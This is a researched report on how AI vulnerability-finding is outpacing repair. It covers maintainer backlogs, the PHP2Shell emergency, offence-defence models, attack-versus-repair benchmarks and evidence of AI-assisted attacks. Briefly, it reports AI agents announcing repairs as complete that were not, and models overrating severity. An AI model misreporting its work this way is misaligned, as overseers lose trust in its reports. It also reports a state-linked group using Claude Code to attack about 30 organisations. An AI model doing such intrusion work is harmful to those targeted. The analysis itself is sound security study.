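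The number of duplicates jumped from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the jump means that Anthropic had counted many bugs twice. The total of 37,966 candidates is probably too high for the same reason. Garrity also misreads the duplicates as evidence that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. His September article has better evidence for that point, in 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

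Garrity's doubts about quality are stronger. Anthropic's 94.2% validity rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed, about a sixth of the candidates. Findings also count as valid if somebody else had already reported them or if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix them.

Claude's severity ratings now look less accurate than they did in April, when experts agreed exactly with them on 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Claude rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were high or critical. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

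VulnCheck found 442 flaws with CVE identifiers whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this to mean that Anthropic overstated the danger. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers took an interest, as the project intended. Mosk's results are ambiguous in the same way.

VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, so it has an interest in the argument too. More importantly, the ledger covers only open-source software. It omits whatever Microsoft or Cisco fixed in their own products, so a poor record in the ledger can't show that Glasswing as a whole failed.

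### Why large firms kept pace and volunteers did not

In the three weeks before 22 May, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, and the publicly available model Opus 4.7. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure.

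A company that searches its own code also controls how fast the findings arrive. It can scan one product at a time, show each result to the engineer who wrote the code, and pause when repairs fall behind. Larkspur's two volunteers can't control how many reports strangers send them, and they have to check that each one is real before they can start on a patch. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

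This also explains why Mosk found no slowdown in repair while the ledger was filling up. The Linux distributions in his data were mostly passing on fixes that already existed, whereas most of the flaws pending in the ledger still need one written.

Anthropic also had too few reviewers. Poireault reports that by early October it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It then opened a scanning service that lets maintainers request a search of their own project and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked to receive everything. Some maintainers evidently want unchecked results, but they then have to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up with.

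Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Most projects have been scanned less than curl, so a larger share of their reports should be valid, but reviewing each of the 19 rejected reports still took someone's time.

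Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs his own small AI search, which verifies every finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny, Cornelißen is describing his own work, and the checking limits how many flaws he can report.

Funding more searches won't solve this by itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer has to read it and take responsibility for it. To protect its maintainers' time, curl has since 26 October accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, so attackers can read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers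 can.

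## Why repair is slower than discovery

People recorded software flaws faster in 2026 than ever before. Roughly 100,000 entered the CVE catalogue by mid-November, or about 310 a day. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, and the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that this was more than it had fixed in any earlier full year.

AI has made flaws easy to find, and it now helps with most of the steps that follow, from checking a report to installing the patch. But it helps much less with some steps than with others, and the slowest step limits how many flaws get fixed.

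### Checking and ranking reports

A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles security reports for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 14 October. It closed another 106 reports, about seven for every published vulnerability, because they were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or could not be reproduced. The team still had a backlog.

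AI created much of this work by making reports easy to write, and it now does some of the work too. The team uses Daybreak Red, the more restricted tier of OpenAI's access programme, to test whether reported attacks do what the finders claim and to group reports that have the same underlying cause. But people try to reproduce each problem before the team replies to the finder, and they set its severity. Ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one.

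To rank a flaw, the team needs to know which input an attacker controls, in what kind of program, and what the attacker gains. Daubois writes that finders gloss over these details more than anything else. A model can help by building a working exploit, which is much better evidence of danger than an argument that one might exist. When models only estimate severity, they tend to rate it too high. Claude, for example, gave flaws higher ratings than the maintainers who received its reports did.

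Suppose Larkspur's two volunteers can check 10 reports a month and used to receive eight. Then AI searches double the number of reports to 16. The backlog now grows by six a month, reaching 30 after five months and 72 after a year if neither rate changes. If the volunteers check reports in the order they arrive, one that arrives after five months waits three months before anyone opens it, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would expire before they had started work. With a 30-day deadline, that would happen to reports arriving as early as the second month.

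The backlog grows whenever more reports arrive than the volunteers can check, however good the reports are. If all 16 reports were correct, the volunteers would have more work, because each would also need a patch.

Checking reports faster is of limited help unless volunteers can also write patches faster. Suppose 16 reports arrive each month, half of them are real, and the volunteers can write five patches a month. If an AI tool lets them check 20 reports a month instead of 10, they can clear the backlog of unchecked reports. But they now confirm eight flaws a month and can still patch only five, so a backlog of unpatched flaws grows by three a month. The one clear gain is that they can choose the five worst of the eight flaws to patch.

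As of 22 May, Anthropic had not yet disclosed to maintainers 827 confirmed flaws from its search of open-source software, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had already disclosed.

### Writing, testing and shipping the patch

A model can now draft a patch cheaply. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that searches the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that let an ordinary user take over the machine. In one run, it confirmed 948 such flaws and generated patches for them at a total cost of $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw.

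Someone who knows the kernel still has to read those patches. If each took two hours to review, the whole set would take one person about a year of full-time work. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly, but Linux has many more experienced developers than most open-source projects, and several large companies pay people to work on it.

In the projects Anthropic had scanned by May, high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average probably understates the time needed, because it can include only finished repairs and most of the reported flaws were still unpatched.

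Testing is slow because a patch can break programs that relied on the old behaviour. If Larkspur's new check is slightly too strict, it might reject harmless files from an old scanner that some of the hospitals use. A model can write hundreds of tests and run them overnight, but the volunteers may not know the scanner exists, so the records company and the hospitals have to test the update again on their own systems.

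### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a patch's publication and its installation by users. It is dangerous because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw is. Developers of open-source software can't hide a published fix from attackers, since anyone can read the code. They can delay publication, but their users then stay exposed to anyone who has already found the flaw.

A model can use this information very quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that in Anthropic's June test on Firefox and Windows patches, Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept for a Windows kernel flaw within 31 minutes. It crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and gained full control with eight of them. A crash is much less serious than full control, but it is enough to put a hospital computer out of use. The slowest of the eight full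 exploits took about 5.7 hours.

Attackers have become nearly as fast on some real targets. On 17 July, the makers of WordPress, which many websites use to manage their pages, patched a flaw that let a stranger take over a standard site without a password. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that the first attacks began roughly 90 minutes later. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) also describes attacks within hours. The attacks on BeyondTrust's software in February had taken up to four days to begin. These cases made the news because they were serious, so they show how fast attackers can be but are weaker evidence of their usual speed.

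Installation times vary far more. In April, the company behind cPanel, a program for managing web servers, released a fix about 28 hours after confirming a reported vulnerability. According to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026), more than 98% of cPanel servers worldwide later ran an updated version. That is the company's own count, but it suggests that updates can spread quickly when one company supplies both the program and its patches.

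AI can help a hospital's IT staff test a patch, but restarting a ward's computers at noon is still unsafe. Some old equipment can't be updated because its maker no longer supports it.

A firewall rule that blocks the attack can protect a site until its owner installs the patch. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress, gave paying customers such a rule on the day of the July patch. Users of the free version had to wait 30 days, though the attacks began within hours.

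### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The most widely reported repair of the year involved a fault that PHP's developers first noticed in 2024. While fixing a finding from that year's security audit, PHP's first by outsiders in years, a developer saw signs that PHP could mishandle its own data when it ran out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the delay that followed. The security team suspected that an attacker could use the fault, but knew no way to do it, and gave priority to flaws with a clear impact.

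Every possible fix also had a drawback. Some would have broken existing programs, and others would have required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which funds PHP's development, calls this "a structural failure".

AI made it clear how dangerous the fault was. OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June 2026. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes it as an effort to help open-source projects deal with flaws. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that a stranger could use the fault to run code on a server. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the discovery to Calif's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same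 underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the two flaws before attackers did. That may well be true of how to exploit them, but a PHP developer had noticed the fault behind one of them two years earlier. In this case, AI's main contribution was to turn a theoretical worry into the team's top priority by producing a working attack.

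The repair still took 71 days from the first report. The Foundation paid several people to work on it full-time, eventually through weekends, while Cloudflare, Wiz and others prepared protections. The plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret until then because AI models could produce exploits so quickly.

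On the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE identifiers leaked online, and the PHP project announced that it would publish the patches the next day. That evening CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, issued an advisory, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), although it had no technical details. The advisory warned that the flaws might affect every version since PHP 5, which dates from 2004. It advised organisations to prepare to patch at once and, if they could not, to consider cutting their sites off from the internet.

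Governments across Europe took websites offline (Stanciuc, 2026, *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*). The US National Security Agency also urged people to take unpatched systems offline (Rijo, 2026, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*).

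The patches came out at about 13:30 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages. Server administrators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package, and how to check that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

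Somebody knew about the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. Whittaker thinks the early attackers were highly skilled and had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. Few seem to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had seen 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. No successful attack on a real organisation had become public by that afternoon, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement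 linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported a small, targeted attack, based on findings by the Israeli security firm Dream. On 25 October, Dream observed an attacker, possibly linked to China, who had taken over 25 servers in four countries. Three of the servers were in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker had apparently developed the exploit independently. The attacker's system had Anthropic's coding tool installed, along with settings for using DeepSeek and Kimi models. AI therefore probably helped, but this evidence does not show how much.

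The servers in that attack were firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out. They contained an older version of PHP than any the October release covered. Their owners could not simply install PHP's patch and had to rely on the firewall's maker, much as the hospitals have to wait for the records company to update Larkspur. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US cyber defence agency CISA also confirmed attacks and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to act.

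No mass exploitation had been reported by the end of October. Whittaker says this is because the secrecy largely held and the flaws were hard to exploit. One case is not enough to tell which mattered more. The flaws may not stay hard to exploit, because the security firm Trail of Bits has built, but not released, an exploit that its chief executive says works on ordinary servers. Whittaker warned that many servers still lacked the patch.

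In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The worst fears did not come true, but on 20 October people knew that the flaws were critical, details were leaking and no patch was available. Closing a site that could go offline for a day was a reasonable precaution, though it is unknown whether this prevented any attacks.

The October patches did not finish the repair. Two days after they came out, someone publicly disclosed another serious PHP flaw (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The fix was not due until 19 November, which gave attackers almost four weeks to study the flaw before a patch was available. That day's release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Within days, another flaw had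 reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Specialists had worked for 71 days without finding every variant.

### Attempts to speed up repair

In July 2026 the US government announced a clearinghouse, a central body for handling reports of software flaws. A clearinghouse can merge reports of the same flaw so that a maintainer checks only one. That would have saved PHP's team a little work in August, when Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same flaw, but most of the 71 days went into the repair. Storing unpatched flaws in one place also creates a security risk, because the collection would be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

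The public databases have backlogs of their own. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, reviews security notices and issues CVE identifiers to projects that cannot issue their own. Daubois writes that some of these reviews now take weeks, which can delay projects that depend on them. PHP has issued its own identifiers since 2019 and can publish as soon as a fix is ready. Larkspur's volunteers could seek the same authority but would then have to do the administrative work themselves.

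Paying people to check reports and write patches addresses the shortage more directly. The PHP Foundation set up a security team in May, and Daubois joined in July to help handle reports. Another developer, Daniel Scherzer, joined in September to make PHP more resistant to attack. The Foundation says it could not have had several people working full-time on the October flaws without its funding. In the Larkspur example, one paid developer who could write three more patches a month would stop the second backlog from growing, which faster checking could not do.

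PHP is famous enough to attract such help, but the Foundation is still asking for more. Whittaker says its bug reports are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same. Thousands of smaller projects are in Larkspur's position and have no foundation to raise money for them.

Anthropic and Project Zero are also moving from 90-day disclosure deadlines towards 30-day ones. If Calif had applied a strict 30-day limit to PHP, it would have published the flaw on 10 September, almost six weeks before there was a patch. But waiting was also risky, since an attacker was already trying to exploit the flaws 67 days after the first report. A short deadline makes sense for a flaw with a simple fix, but for one like PHP's, it would have given every attacker the details before users could patch it.

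OpenAI drew on the PHP case to develop a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The choice is difficult because each organisation told early can protect its users but might also leak the flaw. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak would be about 10% with 10 organisations and about 40% with 50. Maintainers are well placed to judge which organisations are worth that risk because they often know who runs their software at the largest scale. They may know much less about the firewalls and other devices that contain an old copy of it.

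## Whether wide availability favours attackers or defenders

Slow repair gives attackers an advantage for now. People disagree about whether attackers would keep it once everyone had a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and they often mean different things by "advantage".

### What the balance measures

Strategists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that the balance makes sense only for a particular goal, kind of conflict and set of opponents. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of the term, including how difficult attacks are, how much damage they do and how much each side spends. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim either way is to shift it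 towards defence.

The answer also depends on scale. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five levels, from one system facing one threat to the whole internet. For example, a self-updating browser can become safer while hospitals become less safe.

For AI, the answer may depend on whether one considers the transition or the long run. During the transition, both sides have the new tools, but most software still contains flaws from earlier decades. In the long run, software makers will have had time to find and fix those flaws and to change how they write software. One can therefore expect a dangerous 2027 and still expect defenders to win eventually. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, argues that neither side's advantage is predetermined, because decisions about AI research and deployment can shift it.

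### Why more searching might help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days gives a precise reason to expect defenders to gain in the end. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D of them and fixes those. On average, the attacker can then use

A × (N − D)/N

flaws, because the defender has removed a share D/N of whatever the attacker found. Better search tools raise both A and D.

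Suppose the program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders always find the same number. The middle column below follows the formula. The only change in the last column is that defenders repair just a quarter of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | The same, if defenders repair a quarter of their finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 23 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
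| 75 | 19 | 61 |
| 90 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

When the two sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, the attacker struggles to find one the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected growing investment to help attackers at first and defenders later. They called the short-term effect of automated search ambiguous and thought the long-run effect would depend on how good the tools became.

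The last column shows how much the result depends on repair. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the attacker's total never falls, however good the tools become. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of reported flaws that developers fixed under different programmes. Developers fixed 71% within 90 days for OSS-Fuzz, an older automated testing service built into projects' own work. They fixed 94% for Google's Big Sleep, which sends maintainers a small number of selected findings. For Anthropic's open-source reports, they fixed 25% when an outside firm had reviewed the reports first and 5% when Anthropic sent them directly.

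Maintainers will eventually fix more of the flaws Anthropic has reported, and the programmes' findings differ in age and severity. But defenders are more likely to gain in the end where owners search their own code, as Glasswing's record also suggests.

Owners can also search a program for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker has a copy, an advantage the model leaves out. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center cites such checks as an example of how good organisation helps defenders cope with complex systems.

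Software owners seem to have gained the most from AI so far. Lbath and colleagues, from the US standards institute NIST and two universities, found that makers and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. That number had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year since 2019. Third parties, such as independent researchers, published only 1.6 times as many flaws as in the same period of 2025.

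The model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives the opposite order. In it, attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to weaken the defender's AI. The second effect grows with the amount of AI the defender has installed, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing more. This is a reasonable worry about AI that monitors networks, since an attacker may learn to fool it. It applies much less to a patch, which keeps working however much AI the attacker buys.

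### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe first assume that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, each repair is more likely to remove one that an attacker would have found, which helps defenders. They think highly optimised tools might create this overlap.

Before AI, there was little overlap between the flaws that different people found. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that other people independently found about 5.7% of a private collection of zero-days each year. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, so at a steady 5.7% a year, a secret flaw would have about a one-in-three chance of being found by someone else in that time.

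*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate of 12.7% among publicly recorded flaws, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. In those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original flaw's disclosure. Ablon and Bogart followed flaws that their owners were keeping for attacks, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws in popular products where many people were looking for them.

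Reports from 2026 suggest much more overlap. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the free file-sharing software Samba, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws are now reported more than once. In a message to the same mailing list, hosted by Openwall, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while they were still secret. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with AI as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues.

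These are developers' impressions of their own projects, and they concern people who report flaws, while attackers may search differently. But an overlap anywhere near a third would further weaken the case for secrecy and strengthen the case for searching. Bagnall adds that makers still have a reason to coordinate their fixes, because AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit.

Tests of AI models suggest that overlap depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to find. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten cheap models look for 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had found with its own AI system. Each model got the right files, typically about 900 lines of code, and four attempts. The best model found 65 flaws. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed the same 11. Nearly all of the 21 were in web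 applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software.

The same model often gave different results from one attempt to the next. In 62% of cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw in at least one of its four attempts. Results overlapped even less on harder targets. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws connected with Mythos, giving each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none.

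The way people organise a search also affects which flaws it finds. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated their work and agents that searched separately found surprisingly few of the same flaws.

A defender who uses a cheap model to find and fix vulnerabilities in a web application will probably remove many of those a criminal with a similar model would find. The same search of an encryption library written in C would leave more vulnerabilities for an attacker with a better model or a different method to find.

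### Whether flaws are running out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that the number of flaws is fixed. Evidence from before AI was mixed on whether searching uses up the flaws in software. Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), questioned whether searching was worthwhile and found no clear sign that it was depleting the flaws in mature software. A year later, Ozment and Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD's flaws after years of audits.

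Data from 2026 show no sign that flaws are running out. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new CVE records in January and 16,949 in October. Software makers and researchers rated 56% of the records published from July to October as critical or high, up from 46% in 2025. In software where the age of a flaw is known, people reported critical or high-severity flaws at least 10 years old between 6 and 11 times as often as in 2025.

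Reports would also rise at first if AI were working through a large but limited stock of flaws, so the rise does not show that the supply is endless. The old flaws are mildly encouraging, because attackers could have used them for a decade and cannot use them on patched machines. But the figures on age cover only a small part of all software, because age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2–3% of other records.

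Curl may be an example of a program that has already been searched thoroughly. The Mythos scan that found one minor flaw in it covered 178,000 lines of code, according to CyberScoop. AISLE later found six more, but the total is still small for a program of that size.

The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on new code. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that American open-source contributors produced in 2024, and the share is probably much higher now. It also cites research that found AI-written code harder to maintain.

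*X.js* (2026) covers security notices for packages that run on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. In 2026, 45% of the notices (125 of 278) were for a flaw of the same class as an earlier one in the same package, and affected a version released after the earlier flaw was patched. AI-written code could explain this, but so could AI audits that find several related flaws at once. The repeats usually came years apart in established packages, but they came within days in AI agents and tools, which are newer and change quickly.

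No one has measured whether AI adds flaws faster than it helps remove them, but searching code before release can more than make up for faster coding, provided developers fix what they find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its developers find and fix a tenth of the remaining ones each month. If new code adds two flaws a month, the total falls towards 20. If AI lets the developers write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, new code adds six a month and the total falls only towards 60. If they also scan the new code before release, and find and fix four in five of its flaws, 1.2 a month get through and the total falls towards 12.

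Software that nobody maintains gets none of this benefit. If Larkspur's two volunteers retire and nobody replaces them, attackers can keep using any flaw they find in it for as long as hospitals run it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic result assumes defenders will invest. Leading technology companies do, but many other organisations don't. Maintenance also does little to protect people who don't install updates. Lbath and colleagues cite the telecoms company Verizon's finding that organisations had completely dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

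### AI attackers against AI repairers

The argument so far assumes that defenders can repair a flaw about as well as attackers can exploit it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by having AI agents both exploit and repair flaws in the same software.

The researchers used five software environments, each with a program and its tests. Four involved flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they built for the study. Seven AI systems had up to three hours for each task. For an attack, the system had to submit an exploit. For a repair, it had to stop the attack and keep the program working. Ordinary test software, with no AI judge, scored each result from 0 to 1.

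| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Systems scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair. The open-weight GLM-5.3 attacked about as well as Claude Opus 5 (0.593 against 0.600) and had the best repair score of all seven systems, at 0.315.

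OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.133 for attack, although it is among the strongest models on other exploit tests. Its safeguards may have lowered its score, since OpenAI's own tests show that they block nearly all advanced attack requests from ordinary users. If so, the averages understate what AI can do for attackers.

These results are more informative than those from a public benchmark because the flaws were private. Public benchmarks use old flaws, and the notices, exploits and patches for them are often online. A model may have seen the answer during training, or may look it up during the test. The flaws Heldt and colleagues used had no published solutions, so their test is closer to dealing with a new flaw. However, nobody can be certain that the models' training data contained nothing relevant.

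Most public benchmarks test either attack or defence, but not both. CyberGym and ExploitGym, for example, contain no repair tasks. Heldt and colleagues set both tasks on the same flaw to test whether a model that can exploit it can also repair it. But a repair score of 0.3 and an attack score of 0.3 do not represent equal skill, because the two tasks have different rules for success. The study also covered only five environments, using software the researchers knew well, so it cannot show whether attackers or defenders lead in software generally.

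A similar comparison tested two models in the same system on 209 published memory errors. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, while the newer GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. The newer model was much better at attacking but hardly any better at repairing. Landolt and colleagues' simulated experts had guessed this pattern for their game, though one pair of models is weak evidence for it.

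Heldt and colleagues then checked whether repairs lasted. They looked at 524 intervals between tests where the original exploit had stopped working and nobody had recorded a change to the software. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18%. This is not the failure rate of finished AI patches, because the intervals include half-finished work and many come from the same sessions, so one bad repair could count several times.

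For comparison, an older study of 4,080 human-written security fixes, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that about 7% did not completely remove the flaw. The two figures measure different things, but both are reasons to test a patch by attacking it before relying on it.

A separate experiment let the attacker read each patch and try again. After the defender had changed the code, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. However, a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail.

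The agents were also poor judges of their own work. Of the 12 private-flaw repairs that the researchers checked and the agent had announced as complete, nine earned less than full marks. Telling agents where in the code to look raised their repair scores in three of the five environments, and a program's own developers are well placed to give that help.

OpenAI reports much better results from the Defense Factory, its repair service for selected partners. According to Lbath and colleagues, only 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back. But partners roll back patches that cause trouble, and a patch that leaves attackers a second way in may cause none until someone exploits it.

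### The record of real attacks

Anyone can now download a model that can sometimes break into a small network. That alone does not show that attackers use such models, and even heavy use would not necessarily mean more harm than before. There is strong evidence that the models are available, fairly good evidence that attackers use them, and still only weak evidence that this has increased harm.

The clearest evidence of attackers using AI comes from a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a group the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations that September. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded,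 and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

Anthropic could attribute this work to AI because it had the records. It has no records when attackers run open-weight models privately, so the published cases probably over-represent closed models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence of AI in real attacks, but it has the same problem because it relied on AI companies' own security analyses. Uren reports that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The warning was a call to prepare and did not include a count of attacks.

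On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. They used existing methods, but worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

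This is the best evidence so far that criminals use open-weight models. The timing also fits, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August. But the agency also named resold closed models, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from open weights. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, few can have depended on new zero-days. Making zero-days scarcer would then do little to prevent such attacks, and most of the victims would be organisations that neglect basic security.

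Figures from Japan come closer to measuring actual harm. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, the full month would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring rate.

The breach totals are good evidence that something changed in Japan, but they don't show whether the attackers used AI or, if they did, which models. People think AI played a part in many of the breaches, but the totals can also jump for other reasons. For example, an attack on one company that stores data for hundreds of others might produce hundreds of reports.

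On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. The warning supports the British agency's account of attackers using AI, but it does not establish whether they got into the systems they targeted.

Statistics on exploited flaws are less alarming. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of published flaws, which implies about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026. The increase could mean more harm, but a single flaw may have one victim or a million. The count also includes flaws exploited without AI and excludes intrusions that used stolen passwords. Mosk found no increase in the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms, so any growth has probably come from other software.

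Lbath and colleagues found no sign that attacks have become faster. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days, the median delay between publication and listing has been two to five days every year since 2022. Public exploit code now appears slightly later, at a median of five days in 2026 compared with one or two in earlier years. Attackers had already become much faster before AI could find flaws in real software. Mandiant put the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and at five days in 2023.

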